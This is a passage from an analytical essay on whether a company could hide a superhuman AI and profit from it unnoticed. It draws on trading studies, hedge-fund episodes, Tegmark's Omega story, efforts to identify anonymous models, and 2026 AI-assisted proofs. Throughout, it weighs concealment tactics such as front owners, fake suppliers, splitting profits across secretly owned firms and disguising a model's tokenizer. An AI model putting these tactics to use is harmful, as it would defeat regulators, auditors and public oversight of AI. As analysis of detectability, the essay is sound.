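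Twenty billion dollars would be a fortune for a small laboratory, but only slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Trading would compare better on profit, because Anthropic lost money that quarter and a trading desk doesn't have to supply customers with computing. Mollick's claim about speed is therefore more plausible than any suggestion that trading would be the largest source of money for a company that already sells AI widely to businesses.

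### What tomorrow's newspaper is worth

The informed trader in Kyle's model knows the true value of the asset. A superhuman AI would more likely understand events better, but would still have to work out what they meant for prices. The investment firm Elm Wealth built a game that separates knowing about events from knowing what they mean for prices.

In one experiment, researchers gave 120 adults with training in finance $50 each and showed them 15 front pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, each a day before publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out. Players could bet on or against the S&P 500 stock index and 30-year Treasury bonds, and could borrow money to do so. On average they broke even, and about one in six lost everything. They often misjudged how the market would react to the news, and were especially bad at deciding how much to bet. Six highly successful professional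 traders did much better, turning a notional $1 million into $2.3 million on average.

Bell, Haghani and White (2026), in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, repeated the game in June with language models. A version of Claude set to reason at length did best, guessing the market's direction correctly 67.9 percent of the time and ending with $3.34 million on average. ChatGPT in its high-reasoning mode was right 62.6 percent of the time and ended with $2.76 million. Gemini was right 55.3 percent of the time but lost almost half its money, because it bet more than 14 times its wealth on stocks on an average day.

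The researchers then told the models to draw on a book about how much to invest, which two of the researchers had written. Gemini cut its stock bets to 3.3 times its wealth and finished with about $1.3 million. Its predictions hardly improved. Claude became so cautious that its final wealth fell to $1.37 million, although it was still right roughly 65 percent of the time.

So advance knowledge of the news is quite hard to turn into profit. A strong jobs report can raise stock prices because companies are doing well, or lower them because interest rates may rise. Still, Bell and colleagues used only 15 days, all from the more volatile half of the calendar, and companies have released stronger models since. Predictions also don't have to be right very often to be valuable. Claude's best Sharpe ratio, its average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of its returns, was 0.50 per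 day. That is about 8 per year, which hardly any investment fund sustains.

The trades also used play money, so they didn't move prices. A trader with that Sharpe ratio could quickly multiply a few million dollars, but its trades would soon be large enough to move prices and lower its rate of return. This market impact would limit such an AI's profits long before its ability to predict did.

Anyone who could see the daily results would notice such a trader quickly. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 per day, the running total is three standard deviations above zero after 36 trading days. At 0.1 per day, it takes 900 trading days, or about three and a half years. But few outsiders see a private firm's daily results, so most have to look for signs in prices and trading volume.

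### Whether informed trading shows

Economists have tried to estimate the amount of informed trading from market data. One measure, Kyle's λ, is how strongly the price responds to orders, which should increase when the market maker fears that the people placing them have private information. Another, the Amihud measure, divides a stock's daily price move by the dollar volume traded, so it is high when a little trading moves the price a lot.

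These measures are hard to check because researchers seldom know who was informed. *Do prices reveal the presence of informed trading?* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2012; later version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2015) gets around this by studying trades by activist investors. Those who buy more than 5 percent of an American company in order to influence its management must file a Schedule 13D, which lists their trades over the previous 60 days. Other investors don't know about their plans until they file. Share prices rose about 6 percent more than the market around the filing, so the activists had valuable information.

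The study covered 1,725 filings from 2001 to 2010. The average activist ended with 7.68 percent of the company and bought about half of that during the 60 days. On days when activists traded, estimated price impact was almost 30 percent below its usual level, and the Amihud measure was more than 45 percent lower. Someone relying on these measures would have concluded that there was less informed trading on those days, when there was actually more.

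The activists seem to have achieved this by buying more when trading in the stock, and in the market as a whole, was already heavy. Their purchases affected prices, since the stocks beat the market on those days, but all the other trading masked the rise. Shortly before filing, the activists accounted for as much as 10 to 15 percent of the trading volume in those stocks.

A hidden AI could follow the same approach, and with more than one company to choose from, it could be more selective about which days it traded. But the activists' average gain was only $1.13 million, on a stake of about $30 million. Repeating that 5,000 times a year would bring in $5.7 billion, but it would mean trading in far more of the market than any activist does. The activists' information was also unusual, since it was often their own plan to push for changes at the company, and it stayed valuable for weeks. Collin-Dufresne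 and Fos suggest that the measures might work better for information that soon loses its value, because the trader then can't wait for a busy day.

People who trade on illegal tips also take care to hide. *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's summary of their article in the *Journal of Finance*, covers 530 investigations by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. The cases included more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies from 1995 to 2018. The median insider placed only two trades, over about two weeks. The average profit per trader was $1.27 million, but the median was $95,109, so a few large cases account for much of the money.

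Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested whether insiders responded to legal risk by studying two events that changed it. In 2014 an appeals court narrowed the law on trading with second-hand tips, and the dollar volume of traders who had received such tips then rose by 30.8 percent of its standard deviation. The other event was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in Manhattan known for pursuing insider trading. Among traders within his jurisdiction, a normalized measure of the share of trading that was informed fell by 66.9 percent. These traders also became more selective, and the expected value of the information they acted on rose by 20.3 percent of its standard deviation compared with insiders elsewhere.

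All of these people were caught, so they are not a typical sample of informed traders. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that regulators who screen for unusual volume will mostly catch traders who ignore the risk, so careful traders probably respond to it even more strongly than these figures suggest. They separately checked cases that came from exchanges, brokers and industry regulators, who are likely to notice strange trading patterns, and found that those insiders also responded to risk. This evidence doesn't show how many informed traders were never investigated.

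Even when insiders were caught, the price had moved on average no more than 40 percent of the way toward its post-announcement level by the time they stopped trading. In Kyle's one-round model, the informed trader moves the price halfway to the value he knows.

Unlike an insider, an AI company trading on superior analysis of public information would generally be acting lawfully, so it might not risk a fine. But the risk of revealing its secret AI could have much the same effect as the risk of a fine has on an insider, leading it to place smaller orders and spread them more evenly. If the company instead traded on its customers' confidential data, the usual insider trading laws would apply.

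### Medallion and Situational Awareness

Two investment funds with extraordinary returns show how observers explain such gains. There is no sign that either had a hidden AI.

The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, makes huge numbers of short-term trades based on small statistical patterns in prices. The mathematician James Simons founded the firm. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned about 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits.

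Medallion is a problem for the argument that unusual trading profits would expose a secret AI. Its anomalous returns lasted thirty years and were well known in finance, yet competitors with every reason to copy the method failed to work it out. Outsiders still don't know exactly how the fund earns its returns, and they accept the explanation that Renaissance hired very good mathematicians. When a Senate subcommittee investigated the firm's trading in 2014, it was concerned that Renaissance had used options contracts to lower its taxes.

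But Renaissance kept the fund at around $10 billion by removing outside investors and paying out profits, because larger trades would have moved prices too much. At that size, a 66 percent return is $6.6 billion a year. If this is the most that the most successful quantitative fund could make with its method, a ceiling of $20 billion to $40 billion for a superhuman AI allows for a big improvement.

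Situational Awareness LP grew much faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched it in 2024 to bet on chipmakers, data centers and other companies that would benefit from advances in AI. In October 2025 it managed about $1.5 billion (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). By early July 2026 it had $45 billion. On July 24 Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had returned 439 percent after fees in the first half of the year.

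*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that some people took the fund's gains as proof of genius and searched its quarterly filings for ideas, while critics thought Aschenbrenner was more lucky than smart. Borrowing also magnified the gains, with leverage reportedly as high as 400 percent.

Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, used the Kelly criterion to work out how plausible the return was. The criterion gives the leverage at which a portfolio grows fastest. If μ is the yearly return above cash and σ is the yearly volatility, the best leverage is μ/σ² and the growth rate is μ²/(2σ²). Brown generously assumed a return of 40 percent above cash and a volatility of 50 percent. The best leverage is then 1.6, and the fund's expected growth is about 17 percent in half a year. A return of 439 percent would happen by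 chance less than once in a century.

To average such growth without luck, a trader would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.6, compared with 0.8 in Brown's example. A superhuman AI might well reach 2.6, so if the return is taken alone, a hidden AI explained it better than ordinary skill did. Brown thought luck and excessive borrowing were a likelier explanation, reasoning that lucky people who bet too much are far more common than lucky people with real insight. This reasoning follows Bayes' rule, but Brown was writing in August, after the fund had collapsed.

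In July the fund's stocks fell, and the banks that had lent it money demanded more collateral. The fund lost 67 percent that month, according to a letter seen by Sen and Saini (2026). On July 30 it sold its public stock portfolio to the hedge fund firm Citadel at a discount. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. The portfolio's market value in early July greatly overstated how much money the fund could take out of it.

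The collapse also shows how quickly observers can work out a cause. On July 29 a caller asked the investor David Mann whether he would buy the fund's stake in Anthropic overnight. 赵's *AI股神”崩盘记*, which retells the episode from a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, reports that Mann decided at once that the fund must be desperate, because nobody would otherwise hurry to sell such shares. Word spread and short sellers moved in, which Aschenbrenner compared to a bank run.

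Mann could fit the clue into a familiar story. The investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021 after making concentrated bets with borrowed money, and Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026) immediately described the new episode as a sequel. Traders have no such precedent for a superhuman AI, and would probably try familiar explanations first.

### What rivals, brokers and regulators can see

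Mollick said in 2024, according to Coinlive, that traders would find their good strategies suddenly failing. This is a better objection than any about the company's own profits, because it holds even if nobody can see them. If an AI exploits a pattern, the pattern shrinks for everyone else who uses it. Market makers would probably notice first. They track how prices move after each trade, and if the price keeps rising just after they sell, they know that an informed trader is buying. They can often tell who it is when they trade with known clients, but on an anonymous exchange they may learn only that their losses have increased.

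Strategies also often fail for other reasons. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, an article from the McCombs School of Business, reports that funds that buy some stocks and bet against others lost an estimated 4 percent in less than two months in the summer of 2025, while the broad market rose 8 percent. The article blamed the losses on too many funds holding the same positions, and warned that funds using the same few AI models would crowd together even more. A trader whose strategy fails in 2026 can therefore blame rivals' use of ordinary AI and have no reason to suspect a secret one.

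How much rivals lost would depend on where the AI made its money. Non-bank revenue rose by about $35 billion, or 45 percent, in 2025. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), which supplied the data for that figure, attributes the growth to volatile markets, digital assets, exchange-traded funds and institutions' willingness to trade with firms other than banks. If a hidden AI had taken $10 billion that year, the industry could still have reported record revenue. If the same $10 billion had come from one narrow strategy, the firms that depended on it would have started asking questions within weeks. A company worried about such questions would trade many unrelated patterns, each on a small scale, although the square-root law of market impact makes weak predictions much less profitable.

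Public filings arrive too late to stop much. Managers with at least $100 million in American-listed stocks must list their holdings on a form called 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. This includes companies that invest their own money, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. The form leaves out short positions, currencies and futures. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) described the fund's June holdings on August 17, more than two weeks after the fund had sold them. A later filing listed what the fund owned on September 30, but didn't show whether it still held those stocks when they crashed in October (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*). If an AI opened and closed its positions between reporting dates, they would never appear on the form.

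Schedule 13D filings disclose stakes sooner. Since 2024 activists have had five business days to file, down from ten days in the period Collin-Dufresne and Fos studied. But a company can avoid filing by keeping every stake below 5 percent.

Brokers know far more, because the banks that lend to a fund and hold its securities can see its positions every day. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reports that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase were all working with Situational Awareness during its crisis, and that the brokers were offering its holdings to buyers before the market opened. A company could split its business among several banks so that none saw everything, and they would have less reason to study it if it borrowed nothing, but they would still see that it hardly ever lost money.

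Exchanges and regulators can trace individual orders, and in the United States they built a database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to do this across markets. They mostly screen for manipulation and for suspicious purchases just before an announcement. A client who bought shares in a takeover target two days before the bid became public would attract an inquiry and might have to explain how they knew. Small profits on thousands of ordinary stocks would look like those of any other successful trading firm.

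Even so, a very large total is hard to keep private. Jane Street has no public shareholders and declined to comment on its results, but reporters obtained its 2025 revenue from documents and people who knew the figures. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026), it made $15.5 billion in the last three months of the year, more than Hudson River Trading made all year. The press attributed the record to busy markets and the rising value of Jane Street's private investments.

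## Revenue and products that look too good

Trading might bring one company at most $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Selling products can bring in more, as Anthropic does with revenue of $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. A company that used a hidden AI to raise its sales wouldn't have to worry about market impact, but customers would examine its products, competitors would lose business to it, and auditors and tax officials would read its books.

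### How a hidden AI would become sales

The simplest way for a company to make money from a secret AI is to have it improve a product, which the company then sells under its own name. Customers would notice that the product was better, and competitors would buy it and measure the difference. Auditors check that the sales happened and tax officials check that the company declared the profit, but neither asks who had the idea, and nothing in the books would be false. An AI company has especially good cover, because people expect it to sell better AI every few months.

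The company could also let the AI do work that customers believe people did, such as translating contracts or writing software. Customers would see only the finished work, its price and how fast it came. Outsiders have caught firms using AI this way when it made mistakes. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report after an academic noticed invented references in it. A superhuman AI would presumably not invent references, but customers might become suspicious if they could never speak to anyone who had worked on the job.

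Competitors would try to hire the firm's staff and find hardly any. Auditors and tax officials might notice sooner, because they see the payroll. If a software contractor billed for 5,000 programmers and paid wages to 50, officials would probably suspect fake invoices first, but the contractor would still have to explain who did the work. High revenue per employee alone proves little, since Jane Street made about $11 million per employee in 2025. Lying to customers about its staff is riskier for the firm, because a customer who suspects fraud can sue and demand records.

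Finally, the company could spread the gain over several businesses that nobody connects with it. Each business's customers and competitors would see only one firm doing well. The group's auditors would see more, because a parent company normally has to include the results of every business it controls in its own accounts. Tax officials also look closely at payments between related businesses. To deceive the auditors and tax officials, the company would have to use front owners and lie to banks. This became somewhat easier in the United States in March 2025, when the Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their true owners to a central register.

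### The Omega team

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a secret team that uses all of these methods. Nautilus also published the story, as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team, called the Omegas, works inside an AI company where other employees think they are harmless dreamers. One Friday morning the Omegas start up an AI named Prometheus, which is best at programming other AI systems. By nightfall it has redesigned itself enough times to start earning money.

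The Omegas start with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half of the task categories acceptably well. It writes a small program for each one, and the Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon, earning more than $2 for every dollar they spend. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. The Omegas stop at about $1 million a day because they think that earning more would draw attention. As cover, they use thousands of worker accounts that they opened over the previous months in the names of invented people.

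The customers would probably be satisfied with their transcripts, but Amazon would be harder to fool. If 5,000 accounts shared $1 million a day, each would earn $200. Kotaro Hara and colleagues found in 2018 that the median worker on the site made about $2 an hour. At that rate, each invented worker would seem to work 100 hours a day. With 60,000 accounts the hours would look normal, but every account would need somewhere to send its earnings, and many would need tax details. Anyone who suspected that a machine was doing the work would now think of an ordinary language model. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers on one summarizing task had used one.

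The Omegas next consider computer games, which they expect could earn them $10 billion before long. A security specialist talks them out of it. A game runs on the player's own computer, where the Omegas could not confine code that Prometheus had written, and a curious player might take the code apart. They rule out selling other complicated software for the same reason. An owner that distrusts its own AI therefore has fewer things to sell, and the Omegas limit themselves to products such as text and films.

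They choose animated films so that nobody will ask who the actors are. Their media company charges 49 cents an episode and claims to buy most of its shows from small producers in low-income regions. The fake suppliers are in places few journalists would visit, such as Tiruchchirappalli in India and Yakutsk in Siberia. Local staff handle marketing and tell callers that the production team works elsewhere and isn't giving interviews. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

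At 49 cents an episode, earning $100 million a day would mean selling about 204 million episodes. Real competitors would want to know who was drawing them. A studio that launched dozens of series in a month would normally need thousands of animators, but a rival trying to hire them would find no animators, portfolios, former colleagues or complaints about pay. Indian tax officials would see a supplier that had enormous export earnings but paid almost no wages.

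In Tegmark's story, some outsiders speculate that the company has a very strong AI. The Omegas respond with spokespeople, a disinformation campaign and real screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus. Their network of subcontractors is so confusing that most employees assume somebody else does most of the work. The speculation comes to nothing because nobody can prove it. In 2026 the company could drop the fake suppliers and announce that it made cartoons with AI. Most people would believe this, and few would ask how good the AI was at anything else.

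In the last commercial stage, start-ups around the world launch products such as a battery that charges in under a minute and a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as its best competitors. To the public, this looks like a golden age of science. The Omegas own all of these firms through intermediaries. Prometheus writes the research reports, and the engineers at each site believe the reports come from colleagues at other sites.

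The engineers seem most likely to find out. Someone who receives a series of brilliant reports will want to meet the author, and if engineers at two sites talked, they would discover that each group thought the other had written them. Competitors would buy the battery and learn how it worked by studying it, but they wouldn't learn who or what had designed it.

Splitting the business up also makes the gain harder to detect statistically. Suppose 100 businesses have honest results that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of $10 million a month. If the threshold for suspicion is three standard deviations, each can hide about $104 million over a year, or $10.4 billion together. An observer who knew they had one owner could add up their results. Good and bad months would partly cancel across the businesses, so the most they could hide together would fall to about $1.04 billion.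 Secret ownership lets the Omegas hide ten times as much, and this factor grows with the square root of the number of businesses.

Tegmark's plot shows how many people would have to miss something for such a plan to work. Amazon, the rival studios, several tax offices and thousands of engineers each have a piece of the evidence, and most of them could find an ordinary explanation for it. The plot is not evidence that the plan would work, since Tegmark decides how persistent the journalists are.

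### Whether large gains need wide use

The Omegas make their fortune by spreading Prometheus's work through much of the world economy. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that most of the value of real AI would also come from wide use. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published it in 2025.

Between 1988 and 2022, American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of this, roughly a fifth, to research and development, half of it privately financed. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest from things such as better management and learning on the job.

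They estimate that 10 percent more labor would raise output by about 6 percent, while 10 percent more R&D would raise it by a little over 1 percent. The economy also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor. An AI that can replace workers is therefore worth most in ordinary jobs. A company that used it only for research would also lose much of the benefit to others, because new ideas spread.

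Erdil and Barnett doubt that AI will automate research first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others required things like handling samples, operating equipment or directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. They therefore expect the effects of AI to be "diffuse and salient," with many people losing their jobs before science speeds up dramatically.

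If this is right, a company can't get most of the value of a superhuman AI without using it where millions of people can see it, which supports the exposure argument. Erdil and Barnett concede that the data could understate the effect of research. But even if R&D drove all the productivity growth that extra labor and capital don't explain, as some economists assume, it would still matter only about half as much as labor.

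A company doesn't need to capture most of the value, though. American employers pay their workers roughly $15 trillion a year, and half a percent of that is $75 billion, more than Anthropic's current yearly revenue. A very large gain for one company could therefore be hardly noticeable in national statistics. Wide use also exposes a hidden AI only if the company sells that AI or its work, and it could sell something else.

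### Selling a weaker model

A company could sell one model to millions of customers and keep a much better one for itself. The public model would bring in the revenue and would probably cost less to run. Competitors often copy a rival's model by training their own on its answers, but they could do this only with the public one.

The leading companies can already finance a great deal this way. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would need to earn anything from a hidden AI to pay for it. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It then offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would bring in another $56 billion to $63 billion (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI's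 revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

Outsiders tend to treat a company's sales as a sign of how good its AI is. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to customers' dislike of several of its Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Forlini cites a report that partly blames OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Both explanations are plausible, but they concern only the models on sale. If a company sold a mediocre model and kept a superhuman one secret, outsiders who judged its AI by those sales would think it was mediocre.

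Looking mediocre costs a company money. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November was about 20 percent below its own expectations, and the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation. A company with a hidden AI would therefore want its public model to keep up with competitors without getting conspicuously ahead, and could use the hidden AI to make sure it did.

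The hidden AI could also make the public model cheaper to run. If the company kept the savings, its profit margins would rise and its investors would ask why. If it cut prices, it would gain customers and appear to be responding to competition. Such price cuts are common. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

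### Whether a leap would stand out in 2026

The Omegas' $100 million a day seemed astonishing in 2017, but the amount alone would no longer be extraordinary. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. The Omegas' film revenue also grew tenfold in two months, and growth that fast would still be extraordinary.

Profit is an even worse guide. Anthropic's first public S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, covered the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) put the net loss at $80.7 billion, about five times the revenue. Mowshowitz explains that almost all of the loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money that lenders could convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when the shares rose in value. The company had taken in $3.9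 billion more cash than it spent. An observer looking for a few billion dollars of unexplained profit would first have to remove accounting items like this loss.

Anthropic's first S-1 left out the third quarter, and a few commentators claimed that the company was hiding its results. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic hadn't had time to include them, since the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier. Anthropic added the figures a week later.

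OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have to rely on leaks. Three reports describe its revenue in the early autumn of 2026:

| Source | What it measures | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mills (2026), in *Scoop* | Annual recurring revenue, late September | Nearly $70 billion |
| Forlini | Annualized run rate, about the end of September | About $50 billion |
| The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* | Revenue for July to September, multiplied by four | About $40 billion |

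The lowest figure is an average over a quarter in which revenue was rising, which explains part of the difference. The other two describe almost the same date and still differ by $20 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion a month. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. Some companies base theirs on a single day's sales. While this uncertainty lasts, outsiders could not detect a covert gain of $1 billion a month in OpenAI's total revenue. They can learn much more about Anthropic, which listed its shares in November and now has to report every quarter.

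A product that could do something no other product could would still stand out, because customers would test it within hours. But the company chooses what to release, and competitors' releases soon change what people consider normal. Google released a well-received model called Neon in late November, and Amazon followed with its first open model, Ergo, within about a week. If a hidden AI helped a company improve its product a little faster than everyone else, the company would just seem to be slightly ahead of its competitors.

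### Identifying anonymous models

Developers often test unreleased models under code names, and users sometimes try to work out who made a model from its behavior alone. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, also offers anonymous models, usually for free.

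There seems to be no published count of how often the guesses are right. In four well-known cases with a clear favorite and a confirmed answer, the favorite was right three times:

| Code name | Appeared | Favorite guess | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2-chatbot | April 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Quasar Alpha | April 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| nano-banana | August 2025 | Google | Google |
| Hunter Alpha | March 2026 | DeepSeek | Xiaomi |

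Four famous cases are not a representative sample, and some of the guesses relied on clues other than the model's behavior. The name "gpt2-chatbot" pointed to OpenAI, and Google employees hinted that nano-banana was theirs by posting pictures of bananas. Quasar Alpha is a better example of a model identified by its behavior, because it made the same odd mistakes as OpenAI's models with certain Chinese phrases.

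*有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测* (2026), an overview from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, lists other cases. In April 2026 a video model called HappyHorse went straight to the top of a blind ranking, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. Users could tell it was good without knowing whose it was, and Alibaba claimed it several days later. Pony Alpha, which appeared in February, turned out to be an early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, and Elephant Alpha, which appeared in April, came from Ant.

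The most careful attempt to identify a model's developer concerned Ox Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026. 李 reports in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude* that the independent researcher Ben Davis was "99% certain" it belonged to Zhipu's GLM family. Davis studied its tokenizer, the software that splits text into the small pieces, or tokens, that a model reads. For 25 different prompts, Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of GLM-5.3 exactly, apart from a constant 75 extra tokens. Its counts for four test videos also matched those of a GLM model, but not those of other candidates. It used about 1.3 emoji per thousand characters, whereas Claude, GPT-5.6 and Grok used almost none. Zhipu had not confirmed the guess when the article appeared.

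Davis had much stronger evidence about who made the model than about how capable it was. Ox Alpha solved eight of ten programming tasks, while Claude Fable 5 had a success rate of 65 percent. A model with that same success rate would solve at least eight of ten similar tasks about 26 percent of the time.

Users disagreed about who made Union Alpha, released on September 16, and how good it was. Some thought it wrote like OpenAI's models and others took it for a GLM model, so at least one group was wrong. AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！* reports that some testers put its performance close to Astra's. One team gave it 157 tests and scored it one point below a version of Qwen that people can run on their own machines.

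All of these people could question the model directly and see how many tokens it used, but someone who buys a translation or watches a cartoon sees only the finished work. Davis also needed a known model related to Ox Alpha for comparison, and a superhuman AI built in secret might not have one. If its maker wanted to test it on the public, the maker could first change its tokenizer and writing style.

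Releasing a model anonymously can help a company keep a secret. Kokotajlo thought a company could hardly hide an AGI that had to learn continuously from millions of customers. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reports that Ox Alpha's unnamed provider kept every prompt users sent. A company could collect training data this way without giving its name, although users would still see what the model could do.

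### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build a superhuman AI before selling anything. In April 2025 investors valued it at about $32 billion, although it had no product. Outsiders have no customers to interview, no model to test and no sales to compare with a baseline, so a jump to superhuman AI would not show up in its revenue or products.

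Safe Superintelligence is better placed to hide a superhuman AI than to make money from one. Its investors don't expect revenue, so having none looks normal. If it started earning, though, it would have no other revenue to hide the money in. Another billion dollars a month could go unnoticed in OpenAI's revenue, but Safe Superintelligence would have to explain its first billion, at least to its investors and the tax authorities.

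The company also has far less money to build a superhuman AI. It had raised about $3 billion by late 2025, while Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. The companies most likely to build a superhuman AI first probably have large, fast-growing sales that could hide it.

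## Scientific results, patents and silence

A company can hide extra income among large sales, but it can't hide a breakthrough that it publishes. Luck can explain a remarkable quarter but almost never a correct proof, because nobody writes a hundred pages of valid argument by accident. Experts also know roughly how hard a famous problem is because they know who has tried it and failed. Much the same is true of a working chip design. Experimental science leaves more room for accidents. Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, discovered Teflon in 1938 after a gas cylinder that should have been full seemed to be empty. A company whose AI had designed a new material could claim a similar accident.

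Even after ruling out luck, an observer still has to work out whether a result came from a brilliant person, a publicly known AI or a secret one. The result also shows only the minimum that its creator can do, and the creator might be able to do far more.

### The proofs of 2026

In July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. He had used Claude Fable 5, one of the company's named models, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Others had verified the counterexample by the next morning, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*.

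The larger results came from models that outsiders couldn't use. Several concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved the claim for at least 67.2 percent of the zeros, up from 41.6 percent. The company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). According to Mills, an unreleased model had helped produce hundreds of proofs.

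On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check at the University of Waterloo that finished the next day and found no errors.

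Observers had therefore known for three months that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was unusually good at this problem, but they still badly underestimated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that just before the announcement the forecasting site Metaculus was predicting a proof in about 2035. Claude also underestimated the chance of a proof. Asked about a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05 percent and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. It later decided that its biggest mistake had been to ignore that being asked the question was a sign someone might already have a proof.

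Within a week of the proof's release, bettors raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5 percent to more than 50 percent. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction. Both errors suggest that outsiders find it hard to judge how capable an AI is from its results, even when they know which AI produced them.

If Anthropic had published the proof under a human name, people might not have known that an AI wrote it, except that its length would have given it away. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. But a shorter version was available by November 25, and a company that wasn't in a hurry could have its AI keep simplifying a proof until it looked like a person's work.

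All these results became public because the companies or their employees announced them. They show how much an output can reveal, but they aren't evidence that companies fail to hide results, since outsiders can't count the proofs a company never released. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in September that AI companies rarely disclose their models' failed attempts. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model solves half of the hard problems it tries or one in a thousand.

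Keeping a proof secret would also cost a company little. The prize for the Riemann hypothesis is $1 million, which is trivial for Anthropic. The people involved may care much more about announcing it. Alpöge had his proof by Monday, November 16, asked Anthropic's chief executive about announcing it, and released it that Friday. He called the timing "horrible" but said, "I just could not live if I waited even longer," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). Mathematicians get credit for being first, so a lab that hid such a result would be asking its staff to give up credit for the biggest discovery of their careers.

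### The Navier–Stokes episode

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that it can. The company had started work on the problem a week earlier because of a rumor about someone else.

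Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent most of a year working on related problems using Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result |
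| August 22 | They verify it in Lean |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its new model to work on all the open ones |
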